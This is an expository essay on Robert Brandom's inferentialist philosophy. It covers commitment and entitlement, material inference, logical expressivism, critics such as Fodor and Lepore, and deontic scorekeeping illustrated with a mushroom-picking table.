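# Brandom's inferentialism: authority, responsibility and what it takes to be a subject

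## What Brandom means by a subject

Robert Brandom (born 1950) is an American philosopher of language, mind and logic at the University of Pittsburgh. He studied mathematics and philosophy at Yale and wrote his doctorate at Princeton under the metaphysician David Lewis and Richard Rorty, who wanted philosophers to stop thinking of the mind as a mirror of the world. *Making It Explicit* (1994), his best-known book, defends inferentialism, the view that a claim gets its meaning from what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), a reading of Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, places the same theory within a history of ideas about authority and obligation.

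Both books rely on an unusual view of what it is to be a subject, someone and not just something. For Brandom, being a subject is a standing that someone has when she can bind herself by what she says and does, and other people can hold her to it. He defines it without reference to feelings, a brain or a soul.

Brandom argues that a person is a subject because they can take on responsibility, and that believing things, meaning things and acting for reasons all depend on this ability. Suppose Marta tells her neighbour that the pharmacy is open until nine, but he gets there at half past eight and finds it closed. He can ask her why she said so, and she owes him a reason or at least a retraction. She took on this responsibility simply by making the claim, and she still has it even if she has forgotten the conversation. Suppose instead that he took a clear sky as a sign of a dry evening and got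 soaked. Nobody would owe him a reason, because the sky can't take on responsibility.

### The basic terms

Philosophers call a notion normative when it concerns what someone ought to do or may do, rather than what actually happens. A *normative status* is a standing that settles what someone ought to do or may do. Owing a friend forty pounds is a normative status because it means you ought to repay them, whereas having an empty wallet doesn't by itself put you under any obligation.

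A *normative attitude* is taking oneself or somebody else to have such a status. The neighbour who goes back to complain attributes a responsibility to Marta; if Marta says that she should have checked, she acknowledges it. Brandom illustrated the difference between attitudes and statuses in an interview with Richard Marshall. If a person aspires to be a good philosopher and thinks that she is one, that is only her attitude. Once the people she regards as good philosophers regard her as one too, Brandom thinks the attitude has solidified into a status. The example also contains his account of where statuses come from. One can accept the distinction and still doubt that the esteem of the right colleagues makes someone a good philosopher.

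*Commitment* is the status of being bound by a claim or a plan, including consequences one has not noticed. Anyone who claims that a coin is copper, Brandom told Marshall, has committed herself to its melting at 1085 °C, whether she knows it or not. A commitment therefore differs from a conviction, which is a state of mind, because the speaker may never have thought about the melting point. *Entitlement* is the status of being justified in holding a commitment, which is different from being right. If Marta read the opening hours off the pharmacy door that morning, she was entitled to her claim that it was open, even though a burst pipe had closed it at noon. If she had only guessed, and the pharmacy had been open, she would have been right but not entitled to her claim.

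Brandom explains commitment and entitlement by analogy with obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the analogy cannot be right, and doubts that commitment is normative at all. The objection has some force. On the usual understanding of duties, a person is permitted to do whatever she is obliged to do, but people constantly commit themselves to claims without being entitled to them, as Marta did if she guessed. Someone who calls a coin copper also doesn't acquire a duty to believe that it has copper's melting point, because she can always take the claim back. Perhaps "she is committed to the melting point" just describes what follows from her words, with no "ought" in it. Brandom's best reply is probably that the "ought" applies to the choice she faces. She must either accept the melting point or withdraw the claim that the coin is copper. That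 is a real obligation, though a looser one than the duty to keep a promise. If the reply works, commitment is still normative, but Brandom has to give up the analogy with permission.

*Authority* is the standing to bind oneself or others, or to license others to rely on what one says. *Responsibility* is the standing of being answerable for something, to someone or to some standard. Making a claim involves both, and Brandom (2018) describes it as exercising one's authority to make oneself responsible. When Marta tells her neighbour that the pharmacy is open, she licenses him to set off for it and to tell his wife that it is open. She also has to answer for the claim if someone challenges it.

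"Responsible" also has a separate, purely causal use. The burst pipe was responsible for the closure in this sense, but nobody can call a pipe to account. The plumber who had assured the pharmacist that the pipe would hold may have to answer for the closure, even though he wasn't there that day.

Authority is different from power. A mugger and a tax inspector can both get money out of someone, but a person who escapes the mugger does not owe him the money. Brandom (2015), in *A Spirit of Trust*, illustrates the distinction with a seventeenth-century dispute. Thomas Hobbes derived God's right to command from an irresistible power to punish disobedience. Samuel Pufendorf objected that strength alone cannot put anyone under an obligation. The one who commands must also have done the other some special service, or the other must have consented. This objection goes beyond the distinction itself,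 since someone could accept that authority creates obligations that mere power does not, yet still hold that strength confers authority. Pufendorf thought a ruler must instead deserve authority or receive it from those who obey.

*Sentience* is the kind of awareness animals have in perceiving and feeling, and *sapience* is the capacity to understand and use concepts. A cat that feels the cold is sentient, while someone who can judge that it is cold and conclude that the pipes may freeze is also sapient. Sapience in this sense differs from cleverness. Brandom grants that hunting mammals pursue goals at a high level, and a lioness that cuts off a zebra's escape plainly fits means to ends, but nobody can ask for her reasons and judge them inadequate. Sapience also does not require reasoning well. Brandom distinguishes people's obligation to have good reasons from how far they succeed in having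 them, so someone who reasons very badly is as much a subject as anyone else.

### Kant's normative turn

Brandom takes the core of this picture from Immanuel Kant. Descartes held that thinkers differ from the rest of nature because they consist of a mental substance. On Brandom's reading, Kant held that they differ because they are responsible for what they judge and do. Brandom told Marshall that the difference is "not ontological, but deontological", meaning that it lies in thinkers' duties rather than in what they are made of. When someone judges that the coin is copper, or acts on a plan to sell it, the judgement or action is hers in the sense that she has to answer for it, and being a self is first of all being answerable in this way.

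This reading explains several otherwise puzzling features of Kant's theory. Earlier logicians built judgements out of concepts, but Kant began with the judgement. According to Brandom, this is because a judgement is the smallest thing for which anyone can take responsibility. Someone who says only "copper", without calling anything copper, has said nothing that anyone could challenge. Kant also held that an "I think" can accompany every judgement, yet called it the emptiest of all representations. It would be uninformative as a description of the thinker, but Brandom takes it to mark who is responsible for the judgement, like a signature on a cheque. He takes Kant's companion phrase, "object = X", to mark what the judge has made herself responsible *to*, the thing that sets the standard for whether she got it right.

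A person who judges that a coin is copper takes on what Brandom calls ampliative, justificatory and critical responsibilities. She has to accept what follows from the judgement, for instance that the coin will conduct electricity. She has to have reasons to offer if somebody asks how she can tell. And she has to give up whatever conflicts with the judgement, such as a belief that the coin will stick to a magnet. Together these responsibilities amount to a continuing task of keeping her commitments in rational order, and on his reading of Kant, carrying out that task is what makes her a single self-conscious self.

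Concepts are the rules that determine what the task requires in a given case. Because she applied the concept "copper", she must accept that the thing conducts electricity and drop any claim that it is magnetic. Brandom reads Kant as reversing the usual order of explanation here. Kant starts with what a person takes on in making a judgement and uses that to explain the judgement's content, rather than first saying what the judgement means and then what people do with it. Inferentialism develops from this reversal.

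This responsibility is not specifically moral. Someone who miscounts the chairs in a room has made a mistake and has to correct it, but no one has grounds to blame them. Brandom points out that Hegel, whose view of Kant he follows, begins with the norms that govern concept use and comes to morality only much later.

Some of this may be Brandom's view rather than Kant's. Brandom himself remarks that many readers of Kant have missed the normative theme. He told Marshall that engaging philosophically with a past thinker means using premises one believes oneself to draw conclusions from that thinker's claims, but only after learning what the thinker would have concluded from them. A Kant scholar may well object to the result, but the objection matters little to the theory. If the reading is mistaken, the idea is Brandom's own and needs the same defence.

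### Two other ideas of a subject

In *Making Hegel's inferentialism explicit*, Paul Redding describes Brandom as turning towards linguistic practices and the norms of reasoning in them, and away from Descartes's picture of the mind, which combined conscious experience with mental contents that picture things. Most people would probably define a subject by the first of these, as a being for whom things feel a certain way. Cognitive scientists might prefer the second, and describe a system that represents the world and uses those representations to guide its behaviour.

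*The Commitment to Inference* (Brandom and Ivashchenko, 2019) discusses the proposal by Rorty, Brandom's teacher, to abandon both experience and representation. Brandom agreed about experience, at least in the Cartesian sense of inner episodes that a person knows about just by having them, but he thought representation was too important to give up. He objects to philosophers who use representation to explain everything else and leave it unexplained. He thinks that people do represent the world, and that a good theory would explain how they do so by starting from how they reason.

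Neither representing something nor having experience amounts to answerability. A thermometer represents the temperature, but when it goes wrong people replace it rather than ask it to justify the reading. A newborn in pain has experience in the full sense but does not owe anyone reasons.

But these cases show only that Brandom is talking about something different. A defender of the experiential idea can answer that the newborn is a subject if anything is, and that Brandom has changed the topic. That seems correct as a point about the word "subject". Brandom wants to know what distinguishes creatures who understand, which leaves open whether understanding is what matters most about a creature. A defender of representation can object more seriously that thermometers are crude, and that a system that revises its picture of the world when the evidence changes can get things wrong in a much richer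 sense. "Getting things wrong" already sounds normative, and it seems possible without anyone holding the system responsible. To answer this, Brandom has to show that a representation can be correct or incorrect, in the sense that matters for thought, only against a background of people giving and asking for reasons.

### The chain of claims

Anyone may define "subject" as they please. Brandom's definition is worth testing because he thinks that without subjects of this kind there would be no conceptual thought and no meaning in language. Four claims lead him there:

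- **Meaning is inferential role.** What makes a claim the claim that it is, is when it is appropriate to make it and what follows from making it.
- **Inferential role rests on norms.** The role consists in what a speaker ought to accept and may accept, whatever inferences she actually tends to draw.
- **Norms rest on social practice.** There were no commitments, entitlements or authority until people in practice held one another responsible.
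- **Subjects are made in that practice.** Individuals have the standing to bind themselves only as members of a community whose members treat one another as having it.

A psychologist might agree that meaning comes from inference but add that the relevant inferences are simply the ones people are disposed to make. Brandom answers with the copper coin example again. A speaker who thinks that copper melts at 500 °C is mistaken about what she has committed herself to, but the norms for "copper" bind her exactly as they bind a metallurgist, which is why the metallurgist can correct her. If each speaker's dispositions fixed what she meant, the two might talk past each other. This is a good reason to distinguish what people infer from what they ought to infer, but it does not yet show that the "ought" has a social source. Someone could hold that what supports what is an objective matter that no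 community helped create. Brandom sides instead with an Enlightenment tradition on which norms are part of the human social world, rather than features of nature or divine commands. He then has to explain how a whole community can be wrong about its own norms.

*Making It Explicit*, in a passage that *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms* quotes, describes human sapience as "a status achieved within a structure of mutual recognition", where recognition means treating someone as able to undertake commitments and to hold others to theirs. Sapience is then more like being a citizen than like having a liver. A list of a creature's internal parts would not settle whether it is a subject, which is one reason the question can arise for AI systems.

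The same claim looks circular. Statuses exist only because people hold one another responsible, yet only a subject seems able to hold someone responsible. Brandom denies that either comes first. In *Heroism and Magnanimity*, he argues that the same attitudes of recognition create both the community and its individual selves, much as buyers and sellers came into existence together. This removes the circularity from the definition but leaves a harder problem about origins. At some point, creatures who were not yet subjects must have begun to treat one another in ways that made them subjects, and Brandom needs to describe what they were doing without assuming that they were already giving and asking for reasons.

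## How inference gives claims their meaning

Brandom usually introduces his inferentialism with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is as reliable as a human observer and makes the same noise, but only the observer tells anyone that the thing is red. Brandom asks what the observer can do that the parrot can't.

### What the parrot lacks

The difference isn't reliability. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, the first chapter of *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom points out that a lump of iron also sorts its surroundings into two kinds, by rusting in some and not in others. Nobody thinks that iron has the concept of damp. Adding that the observer is aware of the colour doesn't help much, because the relevant awareness is just understanding what she has said, which is what needs explaining.

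Brandom takes his answer from Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989), an American philosopher who was his colleague at Pittsburgh. Unlike the parrot, the observer knows how to use "red" in inferences. She treats "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured" and as ruling out "That's green". This knowledge is a practical skill, which she may never have put into words. On this account, nobody can have just one concept, because grasping "red" requires knowing how to use some others.

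Brandom makes the same point with an invented word. Suppose you have a device that lights up in front of gleeb things and never makes a mistake. You could sort everything in the house into gleeb and not gleeb, but you would not know what you were saying about a teapot when you called it gleeb.

Someone could probably train the parrot to add "That's coloured" after "That's red", but this would be one more trained response, this time to a sound. Brandom needs the parrot to treat "coloured" as a commitment it took on by saying "red", so that it would have to give up "red" if it gave up "coloured". The example therefore relies on normative notions from the start. Anyone who thinks that commitment is itself only a very complicated pattern of trained responses will see a difference of degree between the parrot and the observer.

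People learn to say "red" when they see red things. Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, agrees that this link is essential to the word's meaning, though a theory built on inference might seem to leave it out. He rejects "hyperinferentialism", the view that relations between sentences alone fix meaning, for everything except logical words and perhaps some mathematical ones. His own "strong inferentialism" also counts links to perception and action. He imagines a culture in which white is the colour of death and people shun whatever they associate with death. Anyone there who calls a thing white endorses a step from seeing it to avoiding it. Calling this step an inference stretches the word, since neither seeing nor avoiding is a sentence. But the step still links the circumstances in which a word properly applies with the consequences of applying it, and people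 can ask whether the step is a good one.

### Inferences that are good because of their content

Someone who learns that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton can conclude that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh. The inference is good because of what "west" and "east" mean, and it would fail if "near" and "above" replaced them. Sellars called this a *material inference*, one that is good because of the content of its non-logical words. Another example is the inference from "Lightning is seen now" to "Thunder will be heard soon". By contrast, "If it's Tuesday, the market is open; it's Tuesday; so the market is open" is good because of its logical form, so it stays good whatever sentences replace those about Tuesday and the market.

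Brandom argues that a material inference such as "It is raining, so the streets will be wet" needs no silent premise that if it is raining, the streets will be wet. Many philosophers would say that it does, because they treat material inferences as formal ones with a premise missing, a view Sellars called a "received dogma". Brandom objects that the silent premise explains nothing. In practice, a speaker shows only that she accepts some steps and rejects others, which gives no reason to credit her with a hidden grasp of logic as well. He also mentions a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's. If every step needs a premise stating that the step is allowed, then the step from this longer list of premises needs another one, and nobody ever reaches the conclusion.

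Carroll's puzzle shows only that people must draw some inferences without a premise to license them. Someone who thinks materially good inferences rely on an unstated premise can reply that the inferences needing no such premise are the formally valid ones. Brandom's better argument is that he can define formally good inferences in terms of materially good ones. An inference is good because of its form if it stays good when we hold some of its words fixed and replace the others in any way we like. Holding "if", "and" and "not" fixed gives logical form, and holding religious words fixed would give theological form in the same way. He sees no way to define material goodness in terms of form.

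### Commitment, entitlement and incompatibility

Inferentialism describes the content of a claim by what it commits a speaker to, what would entitle her to it, and what it is incompatible with. Someone who says "The kettle has just boiled" is committed to the water in it being hot. She may be entitled to the claim because she heard the switch click, or because her sister told her from the kitchen. The claim is incompatible with "The kettle has been unplugged all morning", which for Brandom means that commitment to either one precludes entitlement to the other. Listeners keep track of speakers' commitments and entitlements as a conversation goes on, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

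These notions give Brandom more than one kind of inference. A speaker who says the kettle has boiled is committed to there being hot water, but she is only entitled to conclude that someone is making tea, and she can decline that conclusion without giving up any commitment. Brandom regards commitment-preserving inferences as generalising deduction and entitlement-preserving ones as generalising induction. Incompatibility gives him another inferential relation. "It's scarlet" entails "It's red" because everything incompatible with a thing's being red is also incompatible with its being scarlet.

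A claim's grounds don't determine all of its content. Brandom compares "I will write a book about Hegel" with "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". One can use "foresee" so that whatever entitles him to either sentence entitles him to the other. But the possibility that a bus will hit him is a reason to doubt the inference from the second sentence to the first, so they must differ in content. A claim's consequences alone don't determine its content either. A recruit who knows that soldiers get arrested for being absent without leave, but not what counts as being absent without leave, doesn't understand the charge.

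Most everyday inferences also depend on premises that nobody states. In Brandom's example, someone says of a berry, "It's red". A listener who takes it to be a raspberry can conclude that it's ripe. If she takes it to be a blackberry, she should conclude that it isn't, because blackberries turn red before they turn black. What follows from "It's red" depends on what else she accepts, and this dependence causes most of the problems that critics find in the theory.

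### What "if" and "not" are for

Brandom's *logical expressivism* is his answer to why people have logical words if they can reason well without them. It holds that these words let speakers say openly which inferences they already endorse. He finds the idea in the *Begriffsschrift* (1879), the book in which the German mathematician Gottlob Frege founded modern logic. Before a community has the word "if", its members can treat "The streets will be wet" as following from "It is raining", but they can't say that it follows. Once they have "if", they can state that the streets will be wet if it rains, and somebody can object that the market street has a roof. In the same way, "not" lets them state that two claims are incompatible. On Brandom's view, logic lets people discuss and challenge the inferences they already make, rather than supplying rules for reasoning correctly.

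This lets him explain a well-known restriction on logical words. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", which obeys half the rules for "or" and half the rules for "and". From "Grass is green" we can infer "Grass is green tonk the moon is cheese", as with "or", and from that we can infer "The moon is cheese", as with "and". These rules let us infer anything from anything. Nuel Belnap proposed to exclude such words by requiring that a new logical word license no new inferences among the old sentences. Brandom thinks the requirement is also needed because a word that changed which of the old inferences were good would change the contents of the old sentences, and then it couldn't be used to say what those contents had been.

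Ordinary words face no such restriction, so their use can involve bad inferences. The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett gave the example of "Boche", an old slur for Germans. The ground for applying it is that someone is German, and the consequence is that he is barbarous and more given to cruelty than other Europeans. A person who rejects that inference can't say that there are no Boches, because there are Germans, and she can't say that Boches are no crueller than anyone else, because using the word already commits her to their cruelty. She can only refuse to use it. As Brandom tells the story, Oscar Wilde did this in court. When the prosecutor asked him whether a passage was blasphemy, he replied that the word was not one of his.

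Dummett suggested that the trouble with "Boche" is that, like "tonk", it licenses new inferences among sentences already in the language. Brandom disagrees, because "temperature" did that too when scientists introduced it, and science often advances this way. He objects to "Boche" because nobody can justify the inference it contains. According to his expressivism, we can expose that inference by stating it as "If he is German, he is cruel", which anyone who uses the slur then has to defend.

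The "Boche" example is a problem for one of Brandom's own formulations. He writes that endorsing the inference from lightning to thunder is part of grasping those concepts. But a historian who finds "Boche" in a newspaper from 1915 understands the word without endorsing the inferences it carries. It seems better to say, as Brandom did in 2018, that understanding a remark means knowing what the speaker has committed herself to by making it.

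### Which inferences count?

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore think this approach is backwards. For them, a good inference is one that preserves truth, and truth depends on how words relate to the world. In *Brandom's Burdens* (2001), they ask which inferences are supposed to give a word its meaning. The traditional answer is the *analytic* ones, which hold by virtue of meaning alone, like the step from "sister" to "sibling". Brandom can't use this answer, because he wants to explain meaning by inference. But if material inferences count as well, then it is part of the meaning of "lightning" that thunder follows, although that depends on the weather and not on any rule of English. Nobody knows all the facts that make such inferences good, so they say that, taken to its limit, the view implies that only God would have any concepts.

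Brandom describes two solutions. One, from Sellars, is to count only the inferences that hold in counterfactual cases as well as actual ones. The step from "copper" to copper's melting point counts, because a silver spoon would have had that melting point too if someone had made it of copper. The step from "in my pocket" to "copper" doesn't count, even if I happen to carry only copper coins, because pocketing a nickel wouldn't turn it into copper. Brandom accepts the awkward result that whoever discovers a law of nature changes a concept. In *Brandom Beleaguered*, Fodor and Lepore (2007) find this absurd, since the people who discovered the specific gravity of water surely discovered something about water. They add that a railway timetable also supports counterfactuals (had the train been on time, it would be here by now) without being part of what "train" means.

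Brandom instead follows W. V. O. Quine, who argued that nobody can separate truths of meaning from truths of fact. He therefore lets all correct inferences count toward a claim's meaning. This commits him to *holism*, the view that the meaning of each claim depends on its connections with all the others.

### Can two speakers mean the same thing?

Holism seems to make communication impossible. Ernest Rutherford thought that electrons orbit the nucleus, and he drew conclusions from "electron" that no physicist would draw today. If those conclusions helped to fix what he meant, a modern physicist who says that electrons have no fixed orbits isn't disagreeing with him. Whiting, in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription*, observes that supporters and critics of such theories usually agree that only a distinction between analytic inferences and the rest would help; Brandom can't use that distinction.

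Brandom's replies vary in quality. He suggests that Rutherford's use of "electron" was at least similar to ours, since Rutherford too would have used the word on seeing lightning, gone on to speak of "charge", and avoided a live wire. Fodor and Lepore answer, rightly, it seems, that making a noise during a flash isn't the same as applying a word to it, and that not touching a wire isn't the same as avoiding it. The similarity is therefore either between mere noises and movements, or it assumes the meanings it was supposed to explain.

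Brandom does better when he questions the common picture of communication, in which a speaker copies an idea from his head into the listener's. Suppose a hunter points at an animal and says "That's a deer", and I can see that it's a horse. On Brandom's account, I understand him if I can work out what he will do, given what he believes, and what I should conclude, given what I believe, namely that he is about to shoot a horse. We use the same remark differently, which Brandom compares to Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers doing one dance together although he steps forward while she steps back. Fodor and Lepore call it a truism that understanding consists in one person saying what she has in mind and the other grasping it. Brandom can accept this, since it leaves open what the grasping consists in.

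Fodor and Lepore objected that if you think "dog" implies "animal" and I don't, then we accept different norms. Brandom's best reply is that the same standard applies to everyone who uses a concept, because it depends on what really follows, given true background premises, and not on what each of us accepts. A metallurgist and a speaker who is wrong about copper's melting point are therefore held to the same standard when they use the word "copper". But on this view they share a concept only because both are talking about copper, so Brandom still has to explain in terms of inference how their words came to be about copper.

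### Building sentences out of words

People constantly understand sentences that nobody has used before, such as "The bishop's parrot has joined a rowing club". The usual explanation is that language is *compositional*, so the words in a sentence and their arrangement determine what it means. Fodor and Lepore argue that inferential roles don't combine in this way, so they can't be meanings. In 2001 they only restated this argument, having made it at length elsewhere. In 2007 they used pet fish to illustrate a related difficulty. Someone can be good at recognising both pets and fish without knowing what a typical pet fish looks like.

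Brandom explains what words mean by starting from whole sentences, since only a sentence can be a premise or a conclusion. A learner masters a limited stock of sentences, compares those that share a word, and works out what the word contributes. Two words contribute the same thing if swapping them never turns a good inference into a bad one. She can then combine the words into new sentences. McCullagh, in *Do inferential roles compose?*, argues that this method can account for the examples that Fodor and Lepore use against inferential roles, even on their strict understanding of compositionality.

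The method is also supposed to show what makes a word a name. "Peter walks" implies "Peter moves", whatever name replaces "Peter", but the reverse fails. Brandom holds that no name stands in such a one-way relation to another. Fodor and Lepore offered a counterexample: "Father was at Magdalen" implies "Father was at Oxford", but not the reverse. Brandom replied that the relation would have to hold in every sentence, and that it reverses in "Peter has never set foot in Oxford", which implies that Peter has never set foot in Magdalen. The reply works, although Fodor and Lepore doubt that any learner could check every sentence.

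Brandom concedes that substitution doesn't cover everything. It doesn't follow that an apple is red from its being ripe, or from its being a Macintosh, but it does follow from both together. Nobody could discover this by studying the words one at a time, and one may have to look at apples. Fodor and Lepore reply that speakers look at apples to find out whether "Apples are red" is true, and that they understood the sentence before they looked. Brandom can say that a claim has more content than a speaker understands, as it does for someone who doesn't know copper's melting point. But then he should explain how much a speaker must grasp to understand a new sentence at once, and he says only that the substitution inferences give her a place to start.

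*Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024), which Brandom wrote with Ulf Hlobil, gives the theory a mathematical form that helps with both objections. Standard logic assumes that a good inference stays good when someone adds premises. Hlobil and Brandom drop this assumption, because "The kettle has just boiled, so the water is hot" fails once we add that someone has tipped a tray of ice into the water. *Reasoning and Representing* (Brandom 2025), a lecture handout on the book's ideas, also distinguishes what premises imply from what people go on to infer from them. Speakers accept some sentences by asserting them and reject others by denying them. Premises imply a conclusion when accepting all of them while rejecting the conclusion is out of bounds.

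Hlobil and Brandom can then define the content of a sentence by two lists. The first contains every combination of accepting and rejecting other sentences that is out of bounds for anyone who accepts the sentence. The second contains every combination that is out of bounds for anyone who rejects it. For "It's red", the first list includes both accepting that the berry is a raspberry while rejecting that it's ripe, and accepting that it's a blackberry while rejecting that it's unripe. Two people who disagree about which bush the berry came from can therefore still mean the same thing by "It's red". The problem of holism comes back only if they disagree about the lists, for instance because one of them thinks that red blackberries are ripe.

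The lists for simple sentences also give the content of more complex ones. Swapping the lists for "It's red" gives the content of "It isn't red", because accepting one sentence has the same effect as rejecting the other. A set of premises implies "If it's a raspberry, it's ripe" exactly when the set plus "It's a raspberry" implies "It's ripe". So Fodor and Lepore were wrong if they meant that no theory of inferential roles could be compositional. But this method only combines whole sentences. It can derive the content of "It isn't a pet" from that of "It's a pet", but for "pet fish" Brandom still has to rely on substitution and on what sort of fish people keep.

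## Commitment and entitlement: how speakers keep score

A list of what a claim implies and rules out has no connection, by itself, with anything people do. Brandom makes the connection in *Making It Explicit* by describing conversation as a game in which each player keeps score of everyone's commitments and entitlements. A claim's inferential role is then a rule for changing the score when someone makes the claim.

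### The two sides of an assertion

Suppose Lena is picking mushrooms with Priya and another friend, and she holds one up and says it's a chanterelle. Like Marta with the pharmacy, she has allowed the others to rely on her and taken on a duty to answer for the claim. Priya can repeat the claim to someone else, or use it as a premise and conclude that they can eat the mushroom.

If someone challenges Priya's claim, she can defend it without knowing anything about mushrooms by saying that Lena told her, and then Lena has to answer. If Lena had no duty to answer, her permission would be of little use to Priya, who would have nobody to send the doubter to. This is also why it matters whether a chatbot can take on such a duty. An actor who says the same words on stage gives no permission and takes on no duty, so he hasn't asserted anything.

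Brandom also makes the stronger claim that assertion is the only kind of speech act a language must have. According to *Reading Brandom on Making It Explicit*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of a collection of critical essays with Brandom's replies, Mark Lance and Rebecca Kukla object that no language could describe the world unless its speakers could also call to one another ("Yo, Emma!") and point out what they see ("Lo, a rabbit!"). Brandom replied that he was deliberately defending the boldest hypothesis available, which he admits is implausible at first sight, to learn where it fails. He added that scorekeepers could treat an eyewitness differently from someone passing on hearsay before they had special words for the difference. Scorekeeping works the same way whether or not assertion is the only speech act a language must have.

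### Six moves and three records

Lena, Priya and their friend Omar each keep a record of the commitments they attribute to each of the three, themselves included. The table below follows four claims about the mushroom: that it's a chanterelle, that it's edible, that it has true gills, and that it has ridges instead. A star, a notation MacFarlane (2009) suggests in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, means that the record's keeper also takes the person to be entitled to the commitment. All three friends know that chanterelles are edible. Lena and Omar also know that chanterelles have blunt ridges under the cap instead of true gills, but Priya doesn't.

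| Move | Lena's record | Omar's record | Priya's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lena says that it's a chanterelle. | Lena: chanterelle★, edible★ | Same as Lena's | Same as Lena's |
| 2. Priya says that, since it's a chanterelle, they can eat it. | Lena: chanterelle★, edible★. Priya: chanterelle★, edible★ | Same as Lena's | Same as Lena's |
| 3. Omar turns it over and says that it has true gills. | Lena: chanterelle, edible. Priya: chanterelle, edible. Omar: gills★ | Same as Lena's | Lena: chanterelle★, edible★. Priya: chanterelle★, edible★. Omar: gills★ |
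| 4. Lena says that those are ridges, as on any chanterelle. | Lena: ridges★, chanterelle★, edible★. Priya: chanterelle★, edible★. Omar: gills | Lena: ridges, chanterelle, edible. Priya: chanterelle, edible. Omar: gills★ | Lena: ridges, chanterelle, edible. Priya: chanterelle, edible. Omar: gills |
| 5. Omar peels one away cleanly and says that a ridge wouldn't come off. | Lena: ridges, chanterelle, edible. Priya: chanterelle, edible. Omar: gills★ | Same as Lena's | Same as Lena's |
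| 6. Lena takes back everything she said. | Lena: nothing. Priya: chanterelle, edible. Omar: gills★ | Same as Lena's | Same as Lena's |

Lena's opening remark commits her to two claims, that the mushroom is a chanterelle and that it is edible. She *acknowledges* the first commitment by stating the claim. The second is *consequential*, which means she has it because it follows from what she said.

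Both commitments get a star immediately, although Lena hasn't given any reasons. On Brandom's account, people treat a speaker as entitled by default, until somebody properly challenges her. If speakers had to defend every claim before they were entitled to it, they would have to defend each defence too, and nobody could ever be entitled to anything. Challengers also have to be entitled to their doubts, so a speaker doesn't lose her entitlement just because a child keeps asking "Why?"

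Priya gets her entitlement by deferring to Lena. Omar records what both of them are committed to, but this doesn't commit him to anything, because attributing a claim to someone isn't endorsing it. Lena has permitted him to use her claim, but he can decline.

Omar gets his entitlement by looking. For Brandom, a scorekeeper should treat an observer's report as entitled if she takes him to be reliable about such things, even if he can't say how he does it. John McDowell, another Pittsburgh philosopher, objects that this would make all of us like chicken-sexers, who can reliably tell male chicks from female ones but can't point to any experience that justifies their verdicts. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Brandom accepts the comparison and sees no reason why there couldn't be speakers who perceived everything that way. His view works well for the listener, since a farmer has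 good grounds to trust a sorter who is nearly always right, but those grounds don't answer McDowell's question about what grounds the sorter has.

Omar's report also challenges Lena's claim. Lena and Omar both remove Lena's stars, and Priya's too, because Priya's entitlement came from Lena. Priya sees no conflict between gills and chanterelles, so she leaves all the stars in place. The records differ because each scorekeeper uses the inferences they accept. But Brandom holds everyone who uses a concept to the same standard, so Priya's record is mistaken if gills really rule out a chanterelle.

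Lena tries to recover her entitlement by inference, offering the ridges as a reason to think it's a chanterelle. She is satisfied with this defence, but Omar trusts his own eyes. Priya now realises that the two claims conflict, can't tell who is right, and gives nobody a star. The three records now differ, and there is no official one.

Once Omar has peeled the gill away, Lena has commitments without entitlement, and the others may hold this against her. She corrects this by withdrawing her claim, which removes the commitment she acknowledged and those that followed from it. Withdrawing doesn't commit her to the mushroom being poisonous, because plenty of mushrooms with gills are edible. Priya relied on Lena, but her own commitments stay on the score after Lena withdraws. Priya has to withdraw them herself or find other support.

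### Gaps in the rules

Taken literally, Brandom's definition of incompatibility means that anyone who makes two incompatible claims loses her entitlement to both, since commitment to each precludes entitlement to the other. MacFarlane applies the definition literally, so if Tom has said that boysenberries are blue and now says that they are red, Jill should treat him as entitled to neither claim. Laurier thinks Brandom can't intend this, because Brandom also allows that a person with incompatible commitments may be entitled to one of them.

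Suppose a woman reads on the timetable that the last train leaves at 11:10, and an hour later absent-mindedly tells a friend that it leaves at 11:40. On the literal rule, her slip removes the entitlement she got from the timetable. Laurier proposes that only *entitlement* to one claim should exclude entitlement to the other. This seems better, though it makes scorekeeping harder, since the friend now has to weigh her grounds for each claim instead of just noticing that the two conflict.

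Laurier also finds that Brandom uses "entitled" both for having some reason to believe a claim and for having sufficient reason, all things considered. A person who knows that a match is dry has some reason to think that it will light when struck. If she also knows that it's extremely cold, she has some reason to think that it won't. She has sufficient reason for at most one of these conclusions. The star has to mean sufficient reason. If it meant only some reason, Lena could have kept hers to the end, because the mushroom still had the colour of a chanterelle.

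MacFarlane concludes that inferring has no official place in Brandom's inferentialism, because nothing in the score records why a speaker said what he said. When someone challenges Tom's claim that an apple is ripe, he can recover his entitlement by saying that it's a red Winesap. Jill, who knows that red Winesaps are ripe, then counts him as entitled to the claim again. But MacFarlane points out that she would have to do so even if Tom saw no connection between his reply and his original claim. He gives an odder case using Hesperus and Phosphorus, old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both Venus. An astronomer who knows this would have to treat a man who is entitled to say that Phosphorus is bright as also entitled to say that Hesperus is bright, even if the man thinks they are two different stars.

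Brandom could probably fix both cases by requiring the speaker to accept the step himself before he gets the star. Jill would then need to find out whether Tom knows anything about Winesaps, which is roughly what people do when they wonder if somebody was right by luck.

MacFarlane adds, following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, that the rules don't settle what anyone should infer. If Lena's claim commits her to something absurd, it may be more sensible for her to drop the claim than to accept the absurdity. This is less of a problem for Brandom, whose recent work with Hlobil separates what premises imply from what people should go on to conclude. But it means that his rules are primarily for keeping score and guide reasoning only indirectly.

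### One score or many

Brandom's teacher David Lewis had already compared conversation to baseball in "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979). For Lewis, a conversation has a score at each moment, which includes what the speakers presuppose and how strictly they use vague words. The score determines which remarks are acceptable, but it also tends to adjust to make a remark acceptable. If a man says that his sister is collecting him at six, his listeners usually add to the score that he has a sister, rather than object that nobody had mentioned one.

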